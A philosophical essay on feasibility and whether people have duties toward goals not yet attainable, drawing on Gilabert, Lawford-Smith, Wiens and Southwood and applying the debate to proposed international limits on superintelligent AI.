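# Duties toward goals that are not yet feasible, and what they imply for governing advanced AI

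## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some goals are worth having but out of reach for now, and will come within reach only if people first change a law, an institution, a technology or public opinion. Universal nuclear disarmament and an end to global poverty are standard examples. Moral and political philosophers ask whether such goals already create duties. Even if no one has a duty to achieve them today, someone may have a duty to take the first steps. Much of the debate depends on what "feasible" means. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, two philosophers who did a lot to start the debate, roughly define a feasible state of affairs as one that people could actually bring about.

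Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* gives the example of a person who speaks no Portuguese. She cannot speak it today, however hard she tries, but she can enrol in a class today, and after enough study she will be able to speak it. Enrolling is feasible now, which the literature calls "synchronic" feasibility, because she can do it in her present circumstances. Speaking Portuguese is feasible only over time, which the literature calls "diachronic" feasibility, because she must first take steps that change those circumstances.

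*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement to limit the most capable AI systems, with checks strict enough that rival states could rely on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training everywhere, and each would verify the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist and offer the draft as an end goal.

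That concession still holds. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official's statement that Washington would press the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. In November 2026 President Trump's position was that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Even a much milder text is at least a year away. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

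The language learner's success depends mostly on her own effort, while the agreement depends on several governments, any of which could sign if it chose to. So it matters for whom the agreement is feasible. On Lawford-Smith's account, an agent's own reluctance does not make an act infeasible for that agent, but other people's reluctance is part of the situation the agent has to work in. American opposition is therefore an obstacle for Britain or a campaign group, but the American government could choose to drop it.

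### "So forget it" and "so start making it feasible"

People who agree that governments will not sign such an agreement now may still disagree about whether to work on something else or start making the agreement feasible. The premise alone supports neither conclusion, as the language case illustrates. Someone who speaks no Portuguese should give up on it if she needs the language this afternoon, but not if she is moving to Lisbon in two years.

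One of two opposing worries that Gilabert (2017) describes in *Justice and Feasibility* is "naive idealism", the pursuit of desirable outcomes that have an extremely low chance of success. This worry makes it tempting to dismiss such goals, because effort is scarce and failed schemes can do harm. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, points to the twentieth century's failed experiments in Marxism as a warning about political ideals that don't fit how institutions and people work. In the AI case, a campaign for a full treaty might use up political attention that could have produced a modest law on safety testing.

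"Conservative realism" is the opposite failing, in which people accept a bad state of affairs because they wrongly think they can't change it. Lawford-Smith notes that people living under slavery, or when society confined women to domestic service, might have asked whether emancipation was feasible, and we now know that it was. These examples are powerful, but they are drawn only from successes. Gilabert himself says that political history is full of failed radical strategies as well as successful revolutionary changes, so we can't tell from history alone which way to lean in a new case.

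Southwood finds the same conflict in reactions to demands that no one can meet. Insisting on such demands looks like wishful thinking, but withdrawing them looks too lenient, especially when the people they apply to helped create the obstacle. The charge of leniency has some force for AI, because the governments whose refusal puts an agreement out of reach are among those that would face the demand to sign it.

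Another reason to be careful with "forget it" is that people commonly use judgments of infeasibility to decide which options to consider at all, and Southwood thinks these judgments are too unreliable for that. People say "infeasible" when they mean unlikely, costly, or wrong. They also confuse one proposal with a similar one. For example, someone might dismiss a carbon-neutral economy when only a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices is infeasible.

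All of these mistakes are easy to make about an AI agreement. The claim that the present American administration is unlikely to sign is a prediction about one administration. The agreement would also have real drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues list: the world would lose useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and some paths to authoritarian abuse would open. These are reasons against signing, but people can weigh them only if they first treat the agreement as an option.

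### Duties, reasons and obstacles

A duty is something that morality requires of a person or an institution, so that others may fairly criticise a failure to do it. Someone who could learn Portuguese has a duty to do so only if something makes learning it matter, such as a promise to interpret for a colleague next year. Even then, the promise gives her only a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts but that other reasons can outweigh. If her evenings are the only time she can care for a sick parent, it may be that *all things considered*, after weighing every reason, she should not enrol in an evening class.

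Philosophers often appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", which means that no one has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Under this principle, the learner has no duty to interpret this afternoon. But she is able to enrol this afternoon, so if her promise created a duty to enrol, the principle does not rule it out. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to political goals, because that depends on what counts as being unable when the obstacle is other people's unwillingness.

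Gilabert and Lawford-Smith sort obstacles into hard and soft constraints.

- A hard constraint is an obstacle that no agent can overcome, such as a law of logic or of nature: no policy can pay every worker more than the average wage.
- A soft constraint lowers the chance of success but can change over time, as an institution, a culture or other people's motivation can.

The lack of political will for an AI agreement is a soft constraint for anyone trying to bring one about, though it may still be very hard to change.

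### What would be best, and what to do now

Gilabert separates two questions that the word "ought" tends to run together. An *evaluative* judgment concerns what people ought to bring about if it were feasible. A *prescriptive* judgment concerns what they ought to do given the feasibility constraints they actually face. His illustration compares three ways for an economy to distribute income:

- a highly deregulated competitive economy;
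- an economy where people compete for jobs, but where those from poorer backgrounds get support to develop their talents, for example through excellent public education;
- an economy with the same support, which also supplements the wages of less talented workers.

An evaluative ranking of the three assumes that people could bring about any of them and would be certain to succeed. A luck egalitarian, who thinks it unfair for anyone to fare worse than others through unchosen bad luck, ranks the economy with wage supplements first, the one with educational support second and the deregulated one last. Suppose that wage supplements are infeasible, perhaps because no one can tell how far low earnings reflect a lack of talent. The evaluative ranking stays the same, and the luck egalitarian uses it to choose between the two remaining schemes. The prescriptive judgment is therefore to go for educational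 support.

The same example shows how pro tanto reasons can conflict. If officials could find out who lacks talent only by forcing people to make humiliating disclosures, fairness would still be a reason for the supplements, but privacy and respect would be reasons against them. All things considered, the supplements might or might not be justified.

Gilabert gives several reasons to keep the infeasible scheme in view, besides its use in ranking the others. Doing so should make better-off people a little humble toward those who have had worse luck. If the scheme becomes feasible later, people will be ready to adopt it at once. They may also notice steps within their power that would make it feasible. This last reason is the starting point for his idea of a "dynamic duty", a duty to change present circumstances so that a goal becomes feasible.

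The economist Amartya Sen doubts that describing the best arrangement helps anyone choose among lesser ones. In Gilabert's account of the objection, someone whose favourite wine is red might still choose a glass of white over a blend of both, even though the blend is closer to red. Gilabert replies that we should rank arrangements by the principles behind the ideal, and that outward resemblance to the ideal matters only when those principles make it matter. He admits that he has no general formula for cases where several principles conflict.

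Sen's point applies to AI agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Someone who wants a global pause in order to gain decades for safety research therefore cannot assume that a pause binding only the most cautious countries is the next best thing, even though it looks like a partial version of a global one. They have to ask how much of that time the smaller pause would secure, and what its drawbacks would be.

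Gilabert's distinction also yields two senses in which a situation can be unjust. It is unjust in the evaluative sense whenever it falls short of the morally best situation. It is unjust in the prescriptive sense only when agents fail to bring about something they could and should have brought about. A person who thinks verified limits on AI would be best can therefore regret their absence without accusing anyone of failing to produce them overnight, but can still accuse people of failing to take the steps that were available.

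### Training runs and compute

Proposals to limit "advanced AI" mostly cover general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. They focus on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Advanced AI systems get their behaviour from a training run, an automated process that uses data to adjust up to trillions of numerical settings, called weights, rather than from code written line by line. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a system, and the total used in training is commonly measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can locate and monitor far more easily than ideas.

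This is why compute is so central to the proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Developers have already passed the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that much compute. But compute is only a rough proxy for what a system can do. As training methods improve, developers get more capable systems from the same number of operations, so the draft would also restrict some AI research.

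### The dispute over limits

People disagree about whether AI should be subject to limits like these. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement rests on the claim that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti argues that governments should act without waiting for another warning shot. Expert opinion is more divided than either position suggests. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues respond that even a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable, which is a judgment about how much risk to accept as well as about the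 facts.

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, to be loosened as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in rules that also bind its rivals, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Burnham's proposals centre on human control, the reporting of risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Trump, by contrast, calls the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching, and VOA reports that he vowed not to permit rules that would destroy its potential.

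Trump's objection is evaluative and would stand even if a treaty were easy to conclude. So people have a duty to work toward limits on AI only if the limits are worth having. A person who thinks a ban would do more harm than good can accept that the obstacles are soft and that people could weaken them, and still deny that anyone should try. For that person, the fact that a step makes a ban easier to reach is a reason not to take it. The condition also applies to each proposal separately. Someone might think OpenAI's adjustable limits are worth having and MIRI's long halt is a mistake. They would then have reason to work for the limits while checking that the steps toward them do not also make the halt easier to reach.

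## Fixed and changeable obstacles to a goal

To judge whether a step brings a goal closer, we need a way to describe how far off the goal is. Many recent writers start from the account that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith published in 2012 and Lawford-Smith developed in 2013. On this account, a full claim about feasibility specifies an agent, an action, an outcome, the circumstances and a period of time. Speakers usually leave some of these out, as in the question "Is nuclear disarmament feasible?", which specifies only an outcome.

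Lawford-Smith's main illustration is a vineyard whose grapes will go bad unless someone picks them soon. Picking them is feasible for a nearby fruit-pickers' union with nothing else to do. One person could pick some of the grapes in time, but not all. A crowd of strangers could pick them all if everyone turned up, but they have no way of deciding to. Lawford-Smith counts as agents both individuals and groups with a procedure for coordinating their members, but not crowds.

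This restriction prevents some odd results. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, imagines a plan for everyone on the planet to touch their own nose next Tuesday. If everyone tried, they would probably succeed, so the plan counts as highly feasible if feasibility depends only on what would happen if people tried. Lawford-Smith can avoid this result, because humanity has no common decision procedure and so isn't an agent whose trying we can take for granted. Similarly, she doesn't want to call an end to global poverty feasible just because each country could do its part if the others did theirs, since that ignores how hard it is to get them all to act.

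It can also be feasible *that* something happens without being feasible *for* the person who would do it. In another of her examples, Stephanie could make Jonathan run ten kilometres by threatening to add dairy products to his vegan meals, so it is feasible that he runs, regardless of what he could manage by himself. If it matters that he runs for his own reasons, we have to look at the actions open to him.

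### The binary test and the scalar test

Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes both of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's tests. On the binary test, it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome by some action, in given circumstances, only if no hard constraint rules this out. The words "only if" make this a necessary condition, so failing the test shows that something is infeasible, but passing it doesn't prove the opposite. Lawford-Smith's own version is stronger and uses probability:

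*An outcome O is feasible if and only if some agent has an action A available, within the relevant period, such that P(O | A) > 0.*

Here P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the action. The test is deliberately weak, because Lawford-Smith doesn't want to discard very good outcomes unless we are fairly sure that no one can achieve them. An outcome passes even if the agent will almost certainly never choose the action, and even if the action would almost certainly fail. She accepts that the test is therefore unlikely to rule out many outcomes.

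The scalar test, which concerns soft constraints, does more. In Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's version, one outcome is more feasible for one agent than another outcome is for another agent if, given the soft constraints, the first would be more likely to succeed if each of them tried. Lawford-Smith turns this into a single quantity:

*The feasibility of O = P(O | the best available action).*

The "best" action is the one most likely to bring about the outcome. To judge how feasible it is for someone to break a window, we ask what would happen if they threw a brick at it, and ignore what would happen if they stared at it. The effort an action takes doesn't affect how feasible the outcome is. Staging his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage might take all of a man's time and money, but he can still do it. Betting all your money on black at a casino takes no effort, but the chance of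 doubling it is slightly less than half.

How feasible a goal is depends on whose action we are asking about. Lawford-Smith says it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because he would first have to lift the restrictions on leaving.

Both tests must also specify a date. Like the language learner, an Australian who hasn't registered to vote has to take a step first. She can't vote today, but she can vote in the next election if she fills out an online form.

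Hard constraints can also apply only at a particular time or to a particular agent. Lawford-Smith separates permanent constraints, such as the laws of logic, from "time-sensitive" ones, such as the absolute limit of a builder's budget or workforce, which rule something out now but perhaps not later. She thinks political proposals rarely break the laws of logic or nature but may well exceed time-sensitive limits, because the people who make them don't know what resources are available. Her example is making artificial rain clouds over the Sahara, which depends on technology and on how much money anyone could put into it.

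### Getting there and staying there

Lawford-Smith also asks whether an outcome is *accessible*, meaning that some action could produce it, and whether it is *stable*, meaning that it would last. She cites Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, who think political philosophers should worry more about whether ordinary people can sustain the arrangements philosophers recommend. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, denies that feasibility requires stability. He says it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, although a nudge will knock it over. He would treat stability as something that makes an outcome more desirable.

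Lawford-Smith answers by including the length of time in the outcome. A political recommendation comes with some idea of how long the result should last, so we want to know whether the outcome is feasible *for that long*. For example, it is feasible to keep a top upright for ten seconds but not for a year. This seems right, and it matters for treaties. If governments would sign an agreement but leave it within a year, the agreement is accessible but of little use to someone who wants twenty years of restraint.

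### Resources that run out

Wiens has a deeper objection to the division between hard and soft constraints. Money, institutions and culture can change, but he thinks there are hard limits to how much of each we can obtain, even if we can't say exactly where they are. He also points out that people use "feasible" in a yes-or-no way for things that break no law of logic or nature. For example, Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said that 2017 was not a feasible date for starting a free trade regime across Africa, because conditions there would not let it run smoothly. Lawford-Smith's binary test can't support that judgment, since starting in 2017 would not have broken any law of logic or nature.

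Wiens starts instead from the economist's "production possibility frontier", the boundary between the combinations of goods that an economy could produce and those that it couldn't. He adds technology, institutional capacity and political will to the list of inputs. On his analysis, a goal is feasible only if we can attain a stock of resources that would enable us to achieve it. We might use resources twice, first to convert what we have into what we need, for example by spending money on reforming an institution, and then to pursue the goal itself. Resources used at either stage can't be used for something else. He leaves open what else feasibility might require.

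In his example, a goal needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 units of motivation, 5 units of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to meet each requirement separately but not all of them together, because reforming the institutions would use up the money. The units are invented, but in practice it is easy to make the mistake of assessing each requirement only separately. Three studies might find that a government could raise the funds for a plan, hire the staff and win public support, and the plan could still be infeasible because the government can't do all three together.

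*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) defends the original account. It argues that if there is an absolute limit to the money anyone could raise, that limit is a hard constraint and always was, but there can still be soft financial constraints below it. This is a good answer, and Lawford-Smith's own example of a builder's budget supports it. The remaining disagreement is smaller than Wiens suggests.

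Silva also argues that resources are relative to agents. A group of American volunteers with day jobs may not have time to campaign for both electoral reform and better healthcare. Members of Congress and the president need far fewer resources to change the healthcare system, since they only have to pass a bill and sign it. We therefore can't learn much about what either group can do from the world's total stock of resources. Wiens allows for claims about particular agents, but on his model a goal can count as feasible for someone only if their actions are part of the process that brings it about. A volunteer's actions might be part of the process that leads to a new law without giving her much control over it, so I think Silva's criticism still holds in a weaker form.

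Another of Silva's arguments is less convincing. He says that, on Wiens's view, baking a chocolate cake on Sunday would be feasible only if the cook could also make all her other favourite dishes that day. But the four requirements in Wiens's example all belong to one goal. A closer comparison is a cook who can't bake the cake because she can afford the chocolate or the eggs but not both. Silva suggests assessing each goal separately first, then looking at combinations of goals when deciding what to do all things considered. That works as long as the first stage checks that the agent can pay for all the ingredients at once.

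### "Infeasible now" and "feasible by a long route"

Wiens also thinks it makes no sense to say that a goal is infeasible now but could become feasible. If we could reach it by first changing our circumstances, it is already feasible, though only "by a complicated and protracted series of steps". So on his account there can be no duty to make an infeasible goal feasible.

This disagreement is mostly about words. The learner can't speak Portuguese by this afternoon but can in two years, and Wiens, who also attaches dates to feasibility claims, can accept both statements. Wiens could describe Gilabert's "dynamic duty" as a duty to take the first part of a long route. Either way, the learner has to enrol in the same class. Gilabert's wording has the practical advantage of separating what someone can do today from what they can do only after today's step has worked.

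Silva tries to refute the objection with the example of same-sex marriage, which had little chance of becoming law in the United States in the 1980s and a high chance by the 2010s. But as he acknowledges, the example concerns scalar feasibility, while Wiens's criticism concerns binary feasibility. Wiens can agree that the chances of same-sex marriage rose and still insist that it was feasible all along.

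### The lucky surgeon

The binary test seems too generous when success would be a fluke. Stemplowska, adapting a case from Brennan and Southwood, imagines that someone has a heart attack in her house. She has no medical training. With extraordinary luck, her hands might make the movements needed for successful open-heart surgery, so the probability of success is above zero. But it would be absurd to say that operating is feasible for her.

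Silva replies that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith meant intentional action all along. He distinguishes "simple" from "wide" ability. Anyone holding a fair die has the simple ability to throw a six, which takes no skill. A wide ability requires skill or know-how, the physical and psychological capacity to use it, and usually an opportunity. The untrained surgeon lacks the skill, so Silva concludes that the operation isn't feasible for her.

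This is a doubtful reading of the original account, because Lawford-Smith's formula doesn't mention skill. She also accepts that people who are reluctant to assign a probability of exactly zero may have to call it feasible for one person to pick the whole vineyard. The proposal is still a good amendment to her account. Unlike the untrained surgeon, an expert whose operation succeeds one time in ten would succeed through her ability, and it could be reasonable to ask her to try.

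Stemplowska prefers to measure feasibility by how likely success is. For simplicity, she assumes that an action must have at least a 50% chance of success to count as feasible, though she is open to a higher or lower figure. Under that threshold, the expert's operation would also be infeasible.

### What a threshold leaves out

Any threshold above zero has a similar problem. Suppose a health ministry can fund only one of two plans, and a plan that fails saves no one.

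- Plan A has a 45% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths.
- Plan B has a 55% chance of preventing 100 deaths.

With a threshold of 50%, Plan A is infeasible and Plan B is feasible, so a ministry that considers only feasible plans will choose Plan B. But on average Plan A would prevent 450 deaths (0.45 × 1,000) and Plan B would prevent 55 (0.55 × 100). A cautious ministry might still prefer Plan B, since some decision rules give extra weight to the more likely success, but the threshold excludes Plan A before the ministry can compare the two.

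A threshold also hides progress. If ten years of work raised Plan A's chance of success from 5% to 45%, the plan would still count as "infeasible". If another year raised it to 51%, the plan would become "feasible", and that last year would seem to have achieved everything. Anyone deciding whether to fund the first ten years needs to know that the work would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points.

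Yes-or-no judgments of feasibility have some value because people can't think carefully about every possible option. Southwood argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that feasibility claims serve to determine which actions are worth deliberating about. A ministry with two hundred proposals needs a shortlist, but it can record the estimated probabilities of the proposals it leaves out and return to those proposals if the stakes turn out to be high or the chances improve. Lawford-Smith's threshold of zero avoids ruling out worthwhile options, since an outcome with no chance is never worth pursuing.

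### How far ahead anyone can see

All of this assumes we can estimate the probabilities. Wiens doubts we can do so with any confidence beyond the medium term. To assess a distant and very different society, we would need to know how today's money, institutions and motives interact, how each change would affect the resources available for the next, and which early choices would close off later ones. He thinks this is beyond human cognitive capacity. Silva reports a related worry from David Miller, that someone who takes a first step toward justice today can't tell whether her descendants will take the remaining steps.

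Silva answers that Wiens never says how long "long-term" is, and that over a few decades we can sometimes design institutions that make the future easier to predict. He has in mind "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but which take effect many years later, when the people who would have resisted an immediate change have less to lose. For example, the United States could amend its constitution today to ban meat advertising and require plain packaging for meat, starting in fifty years. He also mentions the French government's 2017 decision to end sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040.

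These examples show less than Silva wants them to. Passing a constitutional amendment against meat advertising would be extremely difficult today, even with a fifty-year delay, so the example mostly moves the obstacle from the future to the present. The French ban is more realistic, but it is still fourteen years away. Silva broadly agrees with Miller and Wiens about goals several centuries off.

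I think the objection is a reason for modesty in both directions. If we can't know that a distant goal is feasible, we usually can't know that it is infeasible either. Silva is right that this doesn't entitle us to assume the goal is feasible, but it does count in favour of steps that are useful even if we never reach it. Wiens proposes studying actual social failures and looking for remedies that, as far as we can tell, leave room for further improvement.

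Knowledge also changes. Hamlin distinguishes "absolute" feasibility, which depends on the true laws of science and the resources that exist, from feasibility relative to what people know at the time. In the early twentieth century, space flight was absolutely feasible but not feasible relative to the knowledge of the day. He adds that if a disease has no vaccine but researchers might discover one, the value of eradicating it can be a reason to fund the research.

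### When waiting makes a soft constraint hard

Soft constraints can change, but leaving a goal alone until its chances improve is sometimes unsafe. Wiens notes that some choices can permanently close off future possibilities, and Hamlin makes a similar point about productive processes that are irreversible or very costly to reverse.

The vineyard shows how this can happen even if no one makes a bad choice. Suppose that picking all the grapes would take one person 50 days, that the grapes will last from Monday to Friday, and that ten pickers live nearby but haven't organised themselves. On Monday morning, their lack of organisation is a soft constraint, because if someone gets them together at once, they can finish the job in five days. By Thursday morning, they have only two days left, enough for 20 days' work between them. The pickers may now be willing, but they can't finish the job in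 time, so a hard constraint has replaced the soft one.

Climate change is a similar case. Lawford-Smith mentions the low-lying countries that rising seas threaten to submerge. For those countries, other governments' reluctance to cut emissions is a soft constraint, which they may be able to weaken. But once the sea has covered a country, persuading other governments can no longer prevent the flood. So there can be an urgent reason to act even when the chance of success is low, if that chance will soon be zero.

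### Four questions about a claim of infeasibility

Southwood observes that competent speakers disagree about whether what is feasible depends on what people are willing to do, and about whether calling something feasible involves a value judgment. A plausible explanation is that "feasible" has several meanings, depending on which facts the speaker holds fixed.

The claim that free buses are infeasible in some city may be true if we hold fixed the current budget and council, but false if we hold fixed only the size of the local economy and the number of buses it could support. A councillor deciding whether to propose free buses this month should probably take the current council as given, but a campaigner planning ten years of work shouldn't, because the council is one of the things she hopes to change. If that is right, no single meaning of "feasible" sets the limits for every moral question,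 and calling a proposal infeasible without saying what is held fixed is not a reason to reject it.

A defender of Lawford-Smith could reply that the campaigner is just asking about a later date. That reply works for the bus example but not for every case, because even when we know the agent and the date, we still have to decide whether to hold the agent's own fears and habits fixed. That question is part of the dispute over whether a lack of will excuses anyone. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* makes the related complaint that the two leading accounts describe constraints from a third-person point of view and so offer little guidance to the person who has to act.

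We can still make most claims of infeasibility much clearer by asking four questions, which I will try out on Jonathan's remark about African free trade.

1. **For whom is it infeasible?** Nigeria couldn't start a continental regime alone. The continent's governments acting together might have been able to, and each of them could at least have worked on the others.
2. **By when?** Jonathan was talking about 2017. His remark leaves open whether a later date was feasible, and whether a delay would make the goal easier or harder to reach.
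3. **Because of which constraint?** Conditions that are "not conducive" could mean bad roads, weak customs services or reluctant governments. "Politically infeasible" is often just as vague. Erman, in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?*, notes that some writers use political feasibility to cover every practical constraint, while others treat it as one constraint alongside economic and psychological ones.
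4. **What could change it?** Money might fix the roads, training might improve the customs services, and negotiation might win over the governments. If several of these are necessary, someone also has to check that the same people can afford all of them in time.

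## Whether "ought implies can" cancels duties toward infeasible goals

Even a clear account of why a goal is infeasible leaves room for a simple objection: if no one can achieve the goal yet, no one has any duty toward it yet. The objection relies on the principle that ought implies can. If O stands for any valuable goal that is out of reach for now, the full argument is:

1. We have a duty to bring about O only if we are able to bring it about.
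2. We can't bring about O now.
3. So we have no duty to bring about O now.
4. If we have no duty to bring about O, we have no duty to do anything for its sake.
5. So we have no duties toward goals that are infeasible now.

The argument must be mistaken, because it would also excuse the language learner from enrolling in a class, even after she has promised to interpret for a colleague next year. It matters where the mistake is, because many philosophers would accept the conclusion if the only alternative were to say that people can have duties to do the impossible.

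### Whether a duty requires ability

Premise 1 applies the principle that ought implies can. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) list Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among the philosophers who accept the principle, and Michael Stocker and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong among the few who reject it. Most who accept it think it is true because of what "ought" and "can" mean.

Southwood, in *“The Thing To Do” Implies “Can”*, defends the closely related principle that deciding to do something is never the right decision if we can't do it. Someone settles whether she *ought* to eat a sixth pain au chocolat by forming a belief, but she settles *whether to* eat it by deciding, and she may decide to eat it while believing that she shouldn't. Southwood argues that a decision to do something can be correct only if it made sense to ask whether to do it, and that this question makes sense only if we can do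 it. For example, he can't sensibly ask himself whether to kiss his wife yesterday, or whether to attend a wedding in New Zealand when cyclones have grounded every flight out of Australia.

This falls short of premise 1, which is about duties, not decisions. To reach it, Southwood would have to assume that whatever we ought to do is also the right thing to decide to do, and he isn't sure that's true. If it's false, he thinks his argument still explains why "ought implies can" is tempting, since people may be confusing it with the truth about decisions. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues for the principle more directly. On his view, obligations correspond to reasons for action, and agents have reasons only for actions they have both the ability and the opportunity to perform. He applies this even to pro tanto obligations, so an impossible act can't be a duty at all, even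 one that other duties outweigh.

The usual objection to "ought implies can" is that it makes duties too easy to escape. Southwood imagines borrowing a prized first edition of Newton's *Principia* and burning it to avoid giving it back. He can no longer return the book, so the principle seems to imply that he has no duty to return it, which sounds absurd. Stocker and Sinnott-Armstrong both raised this kind of objection.

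Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, much as "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. The statement can be true even if the suggestion is false. Southwood replies that this link is too weak. If he promises to open the bowling for his cricket team and then breaks both legs, we can surely conclude that he no longer has a duty to bowl, and a conversational suggestion wouldn't entitle us to conclude that. *‘Ought Implies Can’: Not So Pragmatic After All* adds that speakers can normally cancel a conversational suggestion, for example by saying "in fact, they have all left", but can't always cancel the step from "ought" to "can", and perhaps never can. It sounds odd to tell the injured bowler that he ought to play tomorrow although he can't.

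The burned book seems to count against the principle and the broken legs in favour of it. The obvious difference is that the book burner is at fault. Bradley (2024) connects the dispute with the idea that the meaning of "ought" changes with context, which fits both cases well. If we are asking what each man should do this afternoon, we can rule out returning the book and playing cricket, but if we are asking what each has to answer for, only the book burner has failed anyone. The argument against infeasible goals is meant to tell us what to do now, so it is fair to grant premise 1 for that purpose and examine the rest of the argument.

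### The date a duty begins and the date it falls due

The objection from "ought implies can" is weak in the case of the language learner. Suppose she makes her promise on 1 March 2027, the meeting is on 1 June 2028, and she needs twelve months of lessons. Her duty binds her from March 2027, but what it requires isn't due until June 2028.

On the day of the promise, 1 March 2027, "she can't interpret now" could mean two things. It could mean that she can't interpret that day, which is true but implies only that she has no duty to interpret that day, and no one expected her to. It could also mean that it is already too late for her to interpret at the meeting, which is false, since she can still enrol. Neither reading implies that she has no duty, in March 2027, to interpret in June 2028.

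Defenders of "ought implies can" can accept this. Vranas ties an obligation at a given time to what the agent can do at that time, and in March 2027 the learner can do something that will result in her interpreting the following June. Streumer (2003) also defends a tensed version of the principle in *Does 'Ought' Conversationally Implicate 'Can'?* The same distinction applies to policy. If inspectors need five years to develop a reliable way of checking an AI treaty, no government can join a verifiable treaty in 2027, but a government might still have a duty in 2027 toward a treaty in 2032.

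The word "can't" in premise 2 is also ambiguous. Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, asks whether proportional representation is feasible in the United Kingdom. In one sense it clearly is, because British people could live under it without a change in their nature. In another sense it may not be, because the present system gives most seats to the big parties, which have no interest in changing it. As with the free buses, the answer depends on which facts we hold fixed, and Guillery thinks it is unclear which sense of "feasible" limits which moral claims.

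The argument works only if "able" in premise 1 and "can't" in premise 2 use the same sense of ability. It is plausible that the big parties have no duty to do what they would fail to do however hard they tried, but much less plausible that they have no duty to do what they have no interest in doing. With proportional representation, "can't" is true of these parties only if we hold their interests fixed, so no single sense of ability makes both premises convincing.

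These replies don't work for some goals. If a hard constraint rules a goal out for good, we can't achieve it at any date, so premise 3 is true of every date. For other goals, such as a cure for some diseases, no one knows whether they will ever be feasible. For these goals, whether the argument succeeds depends entirely on premise 4.

### From no duty to achieve a goal to no duty to pursue it

Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1. The principle that ought implies can rules out a duty only if the agent can't perform the act it requires. The learner can enrol, so the principle doesn't rule out the duty to enrol. Stern, in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, argues that the principle is plausible in some form but easy to misconstrue, and reading premise 4 into it would be one way to misconstrue it.

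You can have a duty to take a step toward a goal without having a duty to achieve it, as an example from Gilabert shows. A psychopath threatens to kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck at the first attempt, a 1 in 52 chance. It would be awkward to say that you have a duty to draw the jack, because you can't control whether you draw it. But you clearly have a duty to pick a card, and your only reason for picking one is that it might be the jack. Your son's life gives you that reason whether or not you have a duty to succeed. So premise 4 can't be defended separately by arguing that we take a step only for the sake of the goal, and that nothing requires the step if we have no duty to achieve the goal.

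Southwood notes that people may confuse "ought implies feasible" with the separate idea that no one ought ever to *try* to do what is infeasible. "Ought implies feasible" could be true even if people sometimes ought to try to do what is infeasible.

Premise 4 is right about one kind of case. If nothing anyone ever does could give a goal any chance of success, a step useful only as a means to that goal is pointless. You would have no duty to pick a card if you knew the psychopath had removed the jack of hearts from the deck. But the goals in dispute are different, because the obstacles to them are soft.

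The failure of this argument means only that a goal's present infeasibility doesn't rule out a duty to take steps toward it. Showing that we do have such duties requires a separate argument.

### Whether feasibility limits justice

Some philosophers defend ambitious goals by accepting that we ought to do something, all things considered, only if it is feasible, but denying that justice has this limit. Southwood, in *Feasibility as a constraint on ‘ought all-things-considered’*, finds this view in G. A. Cohen, who wrote that "sometimes justice is unattainable, and we do well to settle for something else". Cohen had in mind conditions of scarcity, in which powerful people will block a just distribution. Joseph Carens similarly holds that justice requires open borders, but says he isn't offering this as advice to presidents and prime ministers.

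Southwood argues that the combination is unstable. He imagines that justice requires Australia to eradicate all social hierarchies, but that doing so would destroy the Great Barrier Reef, which is a strong enough reason not to do it, all things considered. In his example, eradicating them is also infeasible, perhaps because the United States would cripple Australia's economy if Australia tried.

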